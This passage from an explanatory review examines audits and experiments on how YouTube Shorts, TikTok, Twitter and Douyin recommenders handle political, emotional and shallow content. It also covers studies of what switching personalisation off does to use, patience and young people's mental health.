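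*Multimodal Analysis of Content Drift and Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Recommendations*, a doctoral dissertation (Cakmak, 2026), brings this line of work together. It covers Shorts and longer videos, adds a third subject, the conflict between China and the Uyghurs, and proposes the term "multimodal algorithmic drift" for changes in topic, emotion, imagery and the links between recommended videos. It describes the drift as cumulative, which fits poorly with the 2025 Shorts audit, where relevance collapsed in a single step. The dissertation isn't an independent replication, because it comes from the same researcher and reuses the earlier subjects.

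### The "entertainment trap" on long-form YouTube

*Auditing Entertainment Traps on YouTube* (Huang and Yang, 2024) found a more gradual movement from news to entertainment on ordinary YouTube, where videos are longer. Huang and Yang analysed 1.7 million recommendations that another research team had collected in 2019 by visiting popular videos about 20 times each without logging in. Huang and Yang looked at the "Up Next" video, which usually starts automatically when the current one ends, and sorted the videos by the category the uploader had chosen.

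After a news video, the next recommendation was entertainment 18% of the time. After an entertainment video, it was news only 3% of the time. If these were the only two categories, a viewer who let the videos play would eventually reach a balance in which equal numbers of moves went each way:

share of news × 0.18 = share of entertainment × 0.03

Entertainment would then make up six-sevenths of the viewing. Huang and Yang did the same calculation for all 15 categories, using a Markov chain, a model in which each step depends only on the one before. Entertainment settled at 16% and news at 5%. When they also counted film, comedy, games, music and sport as entertainment, its share was 55% and the share for news was 6%.

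Huang and Yang point out that these long-run shares are not forecasts of what people watch. Car videos, for example, made up less than 2% of the sample but had a long-run share of 15%, almost three times that of news. Their share was so high because 97% of the recommendations after a car video were for another car video, so the imaginary viewer rarely left that category.

The first video mattered much more in this audit than on Shorts. Sports videos led to more sport 96% of the time and music to more music 88% of the time. News videos led to more news less often, but news didn't disappear from the recommendations after one step. Part of the difference arises because "news" is a much broader category than the South China Sea, so recommendations can stay within it more easily. The 2019 data also predate Shorts, which launched in 2021, so they can't show how the Shorts recommender works.

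Huang and Yang attribute the imbalance to the revenue that views and engagement bring. Like Cakmak and colleagues, they infer this motive from the business model and use data from visitors without a watch history.

According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, YouTube users' own preferences mainly determined which political videos they watched, and relying only on the recommender led to less partisan viewing on average. This is compatible with a drift towards mainstream videos, but it doesn't show how much of the viewing was political.

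### What accounts with a history receive

A browser without a history gives the system no evidence that the user is interested in politics. Audits with trained accounts can test how much this matters, and one such audit examined Shorts.

In *Recommending Toxicity*, Baker, Ging and Andreasen (2024) set up five accounts on Shorts and five on TikTok, each on a blank phone. On each platform, they used two accounts to pose as boys of 16 and 18 who liked gym, sports and gaming videos. They used two more to look for content from the "manosphere", a loose network of anti-feminist influencers, and one as a control.

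By the last of eight rounds, the researchers classed about three-quarters of the Shorts recommended to the four trained accounts as toxic, mostly anti-feminist and "alpha male" videos. The account of a 16-year-old with ordinary interests received no toxic videos in the first three rounds of about 50 videos each, so an audit of it that stopped after 50 recommendations would have found none. By the fifth round, 76% of its recommendations were toxic.

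Shorts can therefore lead viewers towards contentious videos as well as away from them. The comparison is limited because there were only four trained accounts and most of the videos were about gender, not elections or foreign policy. Right-wing and conspiracy content made up 5.2% of the Shorts recommendations. The summary report gives no figures for the control account, which would have been the closest match to Cakmak's fresh browsers.

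On TikTok, trained accounts have often received more political content than untrained ones. In *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) had accounts watch up to 400 partisan videos, then recorded six days of recommendations. Political content jumped immediately after the training, then declined but stayed well above the level in untrained accounts. It therefore faded from these feeds much more slowly than the topic of the seed videos did on Shorts.

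The contrast was greater in the 2026 Scottish Parliament election. Oh and Rathnayake (2026), in *TikTok's For You Page recommendations during the Scottish Parliament election*, compared an account that looked for news with one that avoided it. Election-related videos made up 81.2% of the first account's feed and less than 6% of the second's. The study used only one account of each kind, and about a third of the first account's election-related videos covered issues such as immigration and the health service without directly mentioning the election.

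A much larger audit suggests the opposite. Ge, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to news and political content on TikTok*, ran about 200 accounts during the 2024 US election. Even accounts that engaged only with news and politics received an average of 1.6 political videos and fewer than 0.3 news videos per session. These counts can't be compared directly with the Scottish percentages. But both studies found that ordinary users supplied more of the political content than news organisations did.

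Differences in how accounts showed interest may explain some of the disagreement. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) found that following accounts and liking videos had the greatest influence on how personalised a feed became. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that passively watched partisan videos did not get a noticeably political feed, although watching was enough in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues. The Shorts browsers weren't logged in, so they couldn't like videos or follow creators, and each watched only one chosen political clip.

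### Politics is not a single topic

TikTok's response also varies with the subject. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) trained 68 accounts on US politics, vaccination, climate change or the flat-earth conspiracy theory. A language model decided which recommendations matched an account's interests, and the account watched those in full, liked them and bookmarked them. Most accounts did the same with cooking videos as a neutral comparison.

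TikTok reinforced the accounts' interest in US politics, but on subjects such as vaccines and climate change it tended to shift accounts towards neutral videos. The accounts also signalled interest in cooking clips, so some of this shift may reflect a ready supply of recipes. Still, the results for US politics show that personalised feeds don't always push political topics out. Cakmak and colleagues tested no domestic US politics, and clips about the South China Sea might fare differently from clips about an American president.

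There is less evidence from Instagram. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) describes one account that followed US political figures and media during the 2024 election and liked political posts. About 41% of the posts in its Explore feed were political. For a TikTok account that followed German parties and political media around the 2025 election, the figure was about 9.7%. The accounts differed in country, election and type of feed as well as platform, so the gap doesn't show that Instagram recommends more politics than TikTok in general.

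Other audits measure which side a feed favours. The later version of the TikTok election study, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), reports that accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5% more content from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos did. By contrast, Pecher and colleagues found a drift towards left-leaning videos in late 2025 and early 2026. In a test by the campaign group Global Witness before Germany's 2025 election, reported by Mezha (2025), right-wing content made up 74% of the partisan recommendations on TikTok and 59% on Instagram. These figures don't show whether a feed avoids political content, because a feed can lean heavily to one side while showing very little politics.

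### Supply and popularity

A low share of political videos may only mean that few exist. If only a few thousand Shorts deal with the South China Sea, a feed drawn from all of YouTube would almost never include one, even with no bias against the subject. The near-zero relevance scores are therefore weak evidence about how the recommender treats politics in general.

Creators may also have little reason to make political clips. Tubefilter cites a survey in which news and political creators had the lowest average revenue of any category. But low revenue could be a result of weak recommendations as well as a cause of low supply. To separate the two, researchers would need to know what share of all available Shorts is political, which Cakmak and colleagues did not measure.

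Popularity ranking has more direct support, because views and likes jumped at the first recommendation in all three sets of chains. But it doesn't always disfavor political videos, since a famous candidate can be as popular as a comedian in an election year. *How candidates evoke identity and issues on TikTok* (2025), a study with about 200 automated accounts, found tentative evidence that TikTok recommended popular campaign posts to every group of accounts, though accounts that followed more news channels saw more of them.

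Ibrahim and colleagues drew random samples from the videos their accounts had received, giving more weight to those with more likes, views, comments or followers. None of the 48 weightings they tried reproduced the Republican skew. Someone could run the same test on a broad sample of Shorts. If weighting by views alone produced as much entertainment as the real feed, there would be no need to suppose that YouTube treats politics differently.

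Among political videos, cheerful ones also don't necessarily get more engagement. *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) analysed 25,292 videos from German politicians and parties, and those with positive sentiment drew significantly less engagement. A system that maximised engagement might therefore rank the angrier of two political clips higher, while ranking a comedy clip above both.

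### Advertisers and deliberate limits

Advertisers may not want their products to appear next to clips about war or elections, which would give a platform a reason to favour lighter videos. The evidence for this on Shorts is indirect. Cakmak and colleagues saw advertisements in the longer sessions and suggest that YouTube may time them for viewers who are paying attention, but this doesn't show how YouTube chooses the videos. The low revenue of political creators is also consistent with advertisers avoiding political videos, though small audiences would reduce revenue too.

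YouTube could also limit political recommendations on purpose. As Ibrahim and colleagues recount, The Guardian reported in 2019 on internal TikTok guidelines which suggested that the company censored subjects sensitive in China, such as Tiananmen Square and Tibetan independence. TikTok also bans political advertising. These examples show that a platform can restrict political content, but not that YouTube does so on Shorts.

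The little evidence about YouTube's policy points in the other direction. According to Tubefilter, YouTube reportedly urged its moderators to be more lenient with sensitive political and social subjects. Moderators decide which videos stay on the platform, though, and YouTube could allow a video without recommending it.

The pattern that Pecher and colleagues found on TikTok would make sense if the company limited videos on subjects that attract misinformation but not on ordinary party politics, or if US politics had more videos and a larger audience. Auditing recommendations can't show whether the pattern comes from such a rule or from a ranking that happens to have the same result.

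### How to separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be true at once. A better experiment would begin with logged-in accounts that share the same history. Researchers might create these by adapting the cloning method Kaplan and colleagues used on TikTok. Some accounts would follow political creators and like their clips, and others would do the same for a scarce but harmless subject such as beekeeping. The political and beekeeping clips would need to match in length, age and number of views, and the researchers would also have to estimate how many of each exist.

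| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| No viewing history | Politics returns once accounts like and follow political creators |
| Small supply | Beekeeping disappears from fresh accounts as quickly as politics |
| Popularity ranking | Political clips appear as often as other clips with similar view counts |
| Advertiser concerns | Political clips that advertisers accept appear more often than those they avoid |
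| Deliberate limits | Political clips appear less often even when history, supply and popularity match |

The last result would still be ambiguous, because YouTube's model might have learned that people swipe away from political clips faster than from equally popular clips on other topics. A system that ranked purely by engagement would then show fewer political clips even without a rule specific to politics.

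Only YouTube could settle whether engagement explains the shift. It could insert random political and entertainment clips into people's feeds, as Kuaishou did for its public dataset, and record how long people watched and whether they kept using the app. Engagement alone might explain the shift if viewers left when shown political clips, but it would be a poor explanation if those clips held viewers just as well and the ranker still placed them lower. An A/B test that switched off any rule specific to politics would then show how much that rule contributed to the shift.

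## Whether engagement favours cheerful, angry or shallow videos

Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) and arousal (how strongly they stir someone up). Joy and anger have opposite valence, but both are usually high in arousal. Contentment and sadness also have opposite valence, but both are low in arousal.

A feed's logs don't record whether a video is cheerful or angry. If one viewer laughs through a 30-second clip and shares it with a friend, and another watches a different 30-second clip in outrage and shares that, the logs show 30 seconds of watching and one share for each. If stirring videos get more watch time and shares than calm ones, a system that maximises engagement will favour them whether or not they are pleasant.

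The idea that engagement favours certain emotions comes from older research on viral content. *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media* (2025) summarises studies in which high-arousal content spread more, whether the emotion was pleasant or unpleasant, while sadness reduced spread. It also cites a review that found some advantage for pleasant content. These studies mostly concern sharing and other active responses, and emotion may affect watching differently.

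### Moderately sensational videos do best

In *A Computational Model of Message Sensation Value in Short Video Multimodal Features*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,007 people to rate Instagram reels for emotional arousal, novelty and dramatic impact. The 1,200 reels covered social issues such as climate change and the war in Ukraine. The researchers then trained a model to predict the ratings from brightness, loudness, the pace of cuts and eight other audiovisual features.

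Reels predicted to be moderately sensational had the most engagement. Engagement peaked at a score of 3.36 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly below the average of 3.51. The fitted curve implies about 14% less engagement for a reel one standard deviation from the peak, and about 66% less for a reel one point away. A 60-second video near the peak had about 12 shots, while a highly sensational one had about 24. Engagement peaked at nearly the same score in another 14,492 videos from TikTok, Reels and Shorts.

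More stimulation therefore doesn't always bring more engagement. But Xue and colleagues measured engagement by adding up views, likes and comments, so views dominate the total. They had no data on watch time. Their model also leaves out what people say in a video and doesn't separate pleasant from unpleasant sensation.

### Disgust in politics, jokes elsewhere

*TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election* does separate them. The table shows how engagement differed when a politician's or party's video expressed a particular emotion, after adjusting for the account, month, political affiliation, and the video's length and pace. A dash means no statistically significant difference.

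| Emotion | Likes | Shares | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | +52.3% | +98.4% | +49.8% |
| Anger | +17.1% | +15.0% | +8.8% |
| Sadness | +12.8% | – | +12.5% |
| Fear | −6.7% | – | – |
| Joy | – | – | – |
| Enthusiasm | −13.5% | −22.8% | −16.3% |

Arousal explains only part of this pattern. Anger and disgust did well, and they were also among the strongest predictors of likes, comments and shares per view, while hope and sadness were not. But enthusiasm is also a high-arousal emotion, and it did badly. In these campaign videos, unpleasant emotions had an advantage over pleasant ones.

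Hostility towards another group was associated with 49% more likes, 79% more comments and 37% more views. The extra views suggest that TikTok showed hostile videos to more people, but the study can't establish why. For example, a scandal might lead both to politicians expressing disgust and to people wanting to watch videos about it.

The effect looks much smaller in Biswas, Javadian Sabet and Lin (2025), *Toxic politics and TikTok engagement in the 2024 U.S. election*, which covers 51,680 political videos. Videos with rude or disrespectful language got 2.3% more likes, comments and shares than similar videos with the same number of views. Because this comparison holds views constant, it excludes any advantage the rude videos have in reaching people and can't show whether TikTok recommends them more.

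Partisan videos had about 2.2 times the median views and interactions of non-partisan ones, but this comparison doesn't account for who posted them. After Biswas and colleagues adjusted for views, author and other factors, non-partisan videos got only 4% less interaction than Democratic-leaning ones.

Funny videos can get more engagement on other subjects. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Engagement-Driving Features in Vaping-Related TikTok Videos*, funny or silly videos had 1.61 times the engagement of other videos (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.00). Dancing and singing made no significant difference. An engagement objective could therefore favour humour in vaping videos and disgust in political ones.

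There is less evidence about how long people watch. In *Why people keep watching*, Lin, Narender and Zak (2022) let participants stop a video whenever they liked, and found that a physiological measure of "immersion" predicted how long they watched. Immersion doesn't indicate whether the experience is pleasant, since people can be absorbed in a comedy sketch or a street fight.

Hübner, Thalmann and Henseler (2025), in *Disrupting the browsing experience*, recorded people's skin conductance and facial expressions while they scrolled through a simulated Instagram feed for up to 150 seconds. Neither arousal nor valence predicted which posts they liked. Their expressions were mostly neutral, with brief spikes of arousal and pleasure. People may therefore often keep scrolling without feeling much.

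### Hiding toxic posts reduced engagement

Randomised experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes one in which 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube installed a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group. That group spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day. A combined index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations, with the weakest effect on YouTube. The extension checked only text, so the experiment didn't test the effect of hiding hostile speech in videos.

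The researchers also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Yet for some of these posts, participants wanted more money to do a later task that involved reading similar ones. People can evidently be curious about toxic posts they would rather avoid.

### Anger on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a real ranking system favours divisive posts. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US Twitter users who each followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

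Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the side the participant opposed.

The table shows how Twitter's selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
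|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | not stated |
| Hostility towards the reader's opponents | not applicable | +0.24 |
| Reader wants to see similar tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Readers felt more anger, anxiety, sadness and happiness from the tweets Twitter selected, which partly fits the idea that engagement favours emotionally arousing content, whether positive or negative. Among political tweets, though, anger increased far more than any other emotion. Readers also had a worse opinion of the other political side afterwards.

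Twitter had found in earlier experiments that the engagement-based feed increased time on the platform. So for political tweets, the feed that increased use also showed people tweets they said they wanted less. Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an impulsive and a reflective self would predict such a gap between use and stated preference, but the audit doesn't show whether any given response was impulsive or reflective.

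Milli and colleagues did not track participants over time, and their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that Twitter previously recommended.

### A side effect of ranking by stated preference

The researchers next simulated a feed based on what people said they wanted, using the ten tweets that each person had rated highest out of roughly 20. These tweets expressed more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's selection.

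The simulated feed also contained less hostility, but mainly because it dropped attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up about the same share of political tweets as before. The feed included fewer tweets from political opponents too, so ranking by stated preference could leave people with a calmer but more one-sided view of politics.

Breaking ties between tweets differently may be a simple way to reduce this problem. Many tweets tied because participants could answer only "Yes", "Indifferent" or "No". When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more of their own side. A real platform would also have more than 20 tweets to choose from, including more civil posts by opponents.

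A later field experiment reduced hostility without relying on people's ratings of individual posts. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a feed that demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters, and favoured constructive dialogue. In a two-month comparison with engagement-based and chronological feeds, people saw less toxic content and still enjoyed using the platform.

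### Why Shorts looked more cheerful

Cakmak and colleagues found that recommendations became more joyful after political Shorts, which seems to conflict with the Twitter results, but the two audits used different baselines. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's selection with recent posts from accounts that users followed. Cakmak and colleagues compared recommendations with hand-picked clips, many of them about territorial disputes, and almost any feed would look cheerful next to those.

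The accounts also differed. The Twitter users followed people who posted about politics, so the ranker had political posts to choose from. The Shorts audit used fresh browsers that followed nobody and received almost no political recommendations, whether angry or calm.

Twitter's ranker also relied on different signals. In April 2023, it ranked posts using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including replies and retweets. People often reply because they disagree, and in the German TikTok study hostility was associated with a larger increase in comments than in views. A feed that ranks mainly by watch time, with little weight on comments, may therefore give hostile posts less of an advantage.

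Short videos may also be more cheerful than text posts before any ranking. In *eMotions* (2025), a collection of short videos mostly from Douyin and Kuaishou, excitement was the largest emotional category, while fear, sadness and tension were less common. If platforms' libraries are similar, a ranker that ignored emotion would still show many upbeat videos, but the collection isn't a random sample of any platform's library.

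Short-video feeds can still show hostile political content. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* reports that automated accounts trained on Democratic content saw anti-Democratic videos 14.2% of the time, while those trained on Republican content saw anti-Republican videos 5.8% of the time. It is unclear how much each difference contributed to the contrast, since none of these audits applied the same method to Twitter and Shorts.

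### Toxic comments on political Shorts

In *Audience Engagement with Political Messaging on YouTube Shorts (Student Abstract)*, Narkar, Vohra and KhudaBukhsh (2025) compared 19,496 political Shorts with 19,342 long videos from 50 conservative and 50 liberal channels. They matched each Short with the long video the same channel had uploaded closest to it in time.

The researchers conclude that Shorts are more toxic and polarised than long videos, but they measured this in the comments rather than in the videos. An automated classifier flagged a larger share of comments as toxic on Shorts than on long videos, with the highest share on conservative Shorts. To measure polarisation, the researchers used a machine-translation method that treats the two sides' comments as different languages. Agreement between conservative and liberal comments was 71.4% on Shorts and 80.1% on long videos.

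The Shorts also received more likes. The paper's abstract states that they received more views too, but its results section reports no significant difference.

Creators might post their most provocative moments as Shorts, which is close to what Narkar and colleagues suggest. The Shorts feed might also bring in more viewers who disagree with a channel, or people might write more carelessly under a short clip. Comments on Shorts were shorter and contained more emoji. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it provides no evidence that YouTube recommends toxic Shorts more often than civil ones.

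### What young adults say they want from news

People may also engage with news that they don't think belongs in their feed. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examines this in 20 US social media users aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and respond as they naturally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed.

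Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with those sources significantly more. This gap arose partly because the researchers kept only people who had engaged with low-quality news and given that type of content at most one coin.

Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 met this condition, so the gap was common. But the condition was easy to meet. An even split would give each post 1.25 coins, so giving a post one coin is hardly a rejection. The instructions also encouraged quick reactions in the first task and a considered choice in the second.

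In interviews, participants used 15 posts to build an ideal feed for an imaginary person. Their feeds were about two-thirds of a standard deviation less similar to a ranking by past engagement than random feeds were. Participants put trustworthy sources near the top and included about as wide a range of political views as the engagement-based ranking did.

The range of views is more encouraging than the Twitter result, where following people's own preferences removed posts by their opponents. People may be more even-handed when they design a feed for someone else. The researchers had also balanced the 15 posts politically, which made a varied feed easy to build.

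*New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower-quality news* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a much larger analysis of millions of posts on seven platforms. Lower-quality news drew more engagement across the platforms, but the political slant that drew the most engagement varied between them. Both studies concern news posts, so they offer only indirect evidence about short videos.

### Measuring the depth of a video

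Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*, tested whether recommenders favour shallow videos. Their Content Depth Score rates how far a video develops a topic, from 0 to 6. The table illustrates the levels with invented videos about bread.

| Level | What the video does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Affect | Mainly amuses or impresses | A loaf collapses and the baker laughs |
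| 1: Point | States an isolated fact or opinion | "Rye is the best bread" |
| 2: Concept | Explains one idea | What a sourdough starter is |
| 3: Procedure | Shows how to do something | How to bake a loaf, step by step |
| 4: Mechanism | Explains causes or conditions | How temperature affects rising |
| 5: Judgement | Weighs evidence | Whether sourdough is easier to digest |
| 6: Model | Develops a principle that applies elsewhere | How to adapt any recipe to a new flour |

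Five people rated a sample of videos, and the researchers tested six language models against those ratings. The best, Qwen3.7-Max, exactly matched the human ratings 78% of the time. It then rated about 150,000 videos from their captions, topic labels and transcripts. Most scored 0 or had too little text for a reliable rating.

The researchers trained 13 recommenders on viewing records and scored the top 20 videos that each one chose for each person. A list's depth is the average level of its videos divided by six, shown here as a percentage. For example, a list with 18 videos at level 0 and two at level 4 would score 8/120, or 6.7%.

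| Dataset | Random choice | The 13 recommenders |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller sample | 6.9% | 6.2% to 8.1% |
| Full dataset | 6.6% | 6.7% to 7.6% |

The recommenders had learned something about people's habits. In the smaller sample, their lists included about 3 to 4% of the videos the researchers had held back for testing, compared with 0.08% for random lists. But what they had learned hardly changed the depth of the videos they recommended.

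### Indifference to depth

In Deng and colleagues' figures, the recommenders look indifferent to depth, although the paper describes the result as a consistent preference for shallow videos. The lists were shallow because nearly all the available videos were. If 5% of a library is deep, a recommender that ignores depth will fill about 5% of its lists with deep videos, and one that prefers shallow videos will include fewer. On the full dataset, all 13 recommenders scored slightly above random choice, so they were, if anything, a little more likely to pick deep videos.

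The test can't show whether TikTok or Kuaishou favours shallow videos, because it used research models and recorded data that covered only videos people had encountered on a platform. If the platform's own recommender had already filtered out deeper videos, the random lists would be shallow too. To detect such a filter, researchers would need to compare the feed with everything creators had uploaded.

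A video with a low score can also be good for the viewer. A brilliant joke scores 0, while a false theory about the stock market could score 6 if it sets out a general model. A silent woodworking demonstration might teach someone a great deal, but it may receive no rating because it lacks a usable transcript. The researchers count a missing rating as 0 when they score a list.

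## Measured effects on viewers and creators

To measure how a ranking objective affects people, a platform could give two random groups the same app and the same video library, and change only what the ranker maximises. Meta came close to this in its live test of its interest survey model, but it measured survey ratings and engagement, not sleep, work or health. Outside researchers can't change the objective, but they can ask people to switch off personalisation, so that the feed no longer depends on predictions about the individual viewer.

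### Switching personalisation off

In *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction*, researchers paid some users of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, to go without personalisation for four weeks. They paid others to stop using Douyin altogether and compared both groups with a control group.

After the four weeks, people who had gone without personalisation used Douyin significantly less than the control group. They also reported working or studying more efficiently, and viewed Douyin more negatively. The people who had given up the app did not significantly change how much they used it afterwards, and to the researchers' surprise their mental health was worse. Cognitive ability and opinion polarisation did not change in either group.

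Oddly, a duller feed reduced later use but complete abstinence did not. Perhaps people who kept opening the app and finding little to watch came to expect less from it, while those who stayed away learned nothing new about it. Mental health also declined among those who quit, so time away from short video shouldn't be assumed to be a gain in every case.

The results probably come from the trial registered as Gao's *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (2022), because the outcomes match. The planned size was 75 people per group. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations and will often miss smaller ones, so the null results on cognition and polarisation rule out only fairly large effects.

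The positive results need caution too. The researchers registered the trial four weeks after the intervention had ended, so the registration can't show that they chose their outcomes before seeing any data. They listed at least seven primary outcomes for two treatment groups. With 14 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about even.

A larger experiment took place in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires the biggest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling. *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) studied 612 people for two weeks. Switching personalisation off significantly reduced problematic use of TikTok but had no measurable effect on mental health or affective polarisation (hostility towards political opponents).

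Participants also felt that the unpersonalised feed adapted to them less. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, people who found TikTok more responsive tended to report better moods, so switching personalisation off may remove something people value. The survey can't show that a responsive feed improves mood, since cheerful people may rate the app more favourably.

Some participants may have dropped out of the EU experiment. SIPS's *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a summary of a conference talk given during the study, mentions 700 users. If those who most disliked the unpersonalised feed were more likely to leave, the remaining sample would make that feed look better than it was.

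### Personalisation and the objective are different things

Neither experiment removed the proxy objective. A feed without data about a viewer can still rank videos by average watch time. Turning personalisation off makes the ranker worse at finding both the videos a particular person loves and the videos that person can't stop watching. We would expect either change to reduce use.

The rise in self-reported efficiency suggests that some of the lost viewing had been interfering with other activities. But participants knew which group they were in and could guess what the researchers hoped to find. The registered Douyin trial switched personalisation off by logging accounts out, which also cuts people off from the creators they follow.

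In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, Gong, Li and Zhang (2025) had students at two Chinese universities browse short-video apps for a fixed time, with personalised recommendations on or off, and then answer questions that measured their patience. Because everyone browsed for the same length of time, any difference in patience must come from what the feed showed or how it felt to use, rather than from how long it kept people watching.

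The laboratory results and a four-week field experiment together indicated that switching recommendations off made people more patient. The effect appeared only in men, which Gong and colleagues attribute to men's preference for highly stimulating videos. The planned samples, about 300 students in the laboratory and 200 participants in the field, were small for a finding about one sex. A third of the field participants were to switch recommendations off, so if half of those were men, the field result for men would be based on about 33 treated people. The team registered the work two years after finishing it.

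### Trials that have not reported

*A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)* (Gao, 2025) is a newer trial that should provide firmer evidence. Gao planned to enroll 750 people in three equal groups, enough to detect differences of about 0.25 standard deviations. The registry entry dates from January 2025 and lists the trial as ongoing, with no results.

*Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction*, the analysis plan by Gao, Gao and colleagues, describes two checks on cheating. A program looks up each participant's online status eight times a day, and participants upload weekly screenshots of their phone's record of app use. The screenshots matter because participants can log out and still watch as guests. Participants also take a pattern-completion test and a Stroop test, in which they name the colour a word is printed in while ignoring its meaning, so the trial doesn't rely only on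 self-reported concentration.

For outcomes measured every week, the plan groups observations by week rather than by person when calculating margins of error. This is a weakness because one person's answers in successive weeks are not independent, so the results could look more precise than they are.

Gong (2025), in *The impact of algorithm and digital addiction on human capital accumulation*, registered a trial with roughly 900 undergraduates in the four weeks before their final exams. It would use university records of grades and attendance rather than self-reports. *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin's Personalized Recommendation Algorithm* is a registered trial of whether people will switch personalisation off after reading about its effects.

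### Heavy viewing and loss of control

Cohort studies follow many more people for much longer, but they don't assign participants to watch more or less. Duan and colleagues published the largest recent one in JAMA Pediatrics in November 2026. They surveyed 10,048 people aged 10 to 18 in southern China once a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Children of the Digital Age's *Short-Form Videos and Children's Mental Health* (2026).

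The researchers distinguished high viewing time from signs of addictive use, such as difficulty stopping. At the first assessment, 11.2% of participants had only high viewing time, 14.6% had only high addictive use and 10.2% had both. Almost six in ten of those with high addictive use were not heavy viewers, so a platform that used watch time to identify them would miss most of them. About half of the heavy viewers did not have high addictive use.

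Young people who repeatedly reported both patterns had the worst outcomes. Each additional yearly assessment at which they reported both was associated with a 63% higher relative risk of a suicide attempt, a 47% higher risk of emotional difficulties and a 66% higher risk of behavioural difficulties. About 4% of all participants reported a suicide attempt, and a 63% increase would raise that risk to about 6.5%.

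These figures could mean that videos harm some young people, that already distressed young people turn to videos for relief, or that trouble at home causes both the distress and the viewing. Participants also reported their own habits and symptoms, and someone in a low mood may judge both more harshly.

Young people who moved from high to low on both measures no longer had a statistically significant excess of suicide-related outcomes or self-injury. But their risk of emotional difficulties was still 63% higher, and their risk of behavioural difficulties 120% higher, than for those who had been low throughout. These higher risks could reflect lasting harm, or the difficulties may have come first.

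An American cohort study of more than 4,200 young people, *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health*, found that high or increasing addictive use was associated with suicidal behaviour and worse mental health, while total screen time at the start of the study was not. The study covered social media, phones and video games in general.

Cause and effect are even harder to separate in a survey of 214 Thai preschoolers. *Association between short-form video media use and inattentive, hyperactive-impulsive, and oppositional defiant* (Aroonkamonsri, 2026) found more inattention, hyperactivity and defiance among children who watched more short video, after adjusting for other screen use and parenting. Caregivers estimated both the viewing and the symptoms. Parents may also give a child a phone because the child is already restless.

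None of these studies compares a feed that maximises engagement with one that doesn't, but Baylor University's *Why TikTok Keeps You Scrolling* describes a survey that did ask about the recommendations. The researchers attribute engagement and addictive use on TikTok partly to recommendations that people find accurate and surprising. But people who watch more also give the recommender more data to learn from, so accurate recommendations could be a result of heavy use as well as a cause.

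### Losing track of time

Interviews for *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) give some idea of what loss of control is like. Many participants described "time blindness" when asked about social media sessions they regretted. Some knew they had scrolled for longer than they intended but carried on, one of them with a deadline approaching. Others noticed how much time had passed only after they stopped.

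The first experience closely resembles Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which the reflective self wants to leave but the impulsive self keeps watching. In the second, people don't notice the time, so they don't stop to decide whether to leave. An on-screen clock might help people who lose track of time, but not those who already want to leave.

People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) report similar experiences. *r/ADHD* (2026) analyses 5,379 posts about digital time management from an online ADHD community. Members often described screens as a default state they fell into rather than an activity they chose, and some used them to cope with feelings about a task they were avoiding. People who manage their time well have little reason to post, so the data can't show how common the problem is. The posts also cover phones and video games generally, so they can't show whether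 a feed's ranking makes it worse.

### The safeguard TikTok withheld

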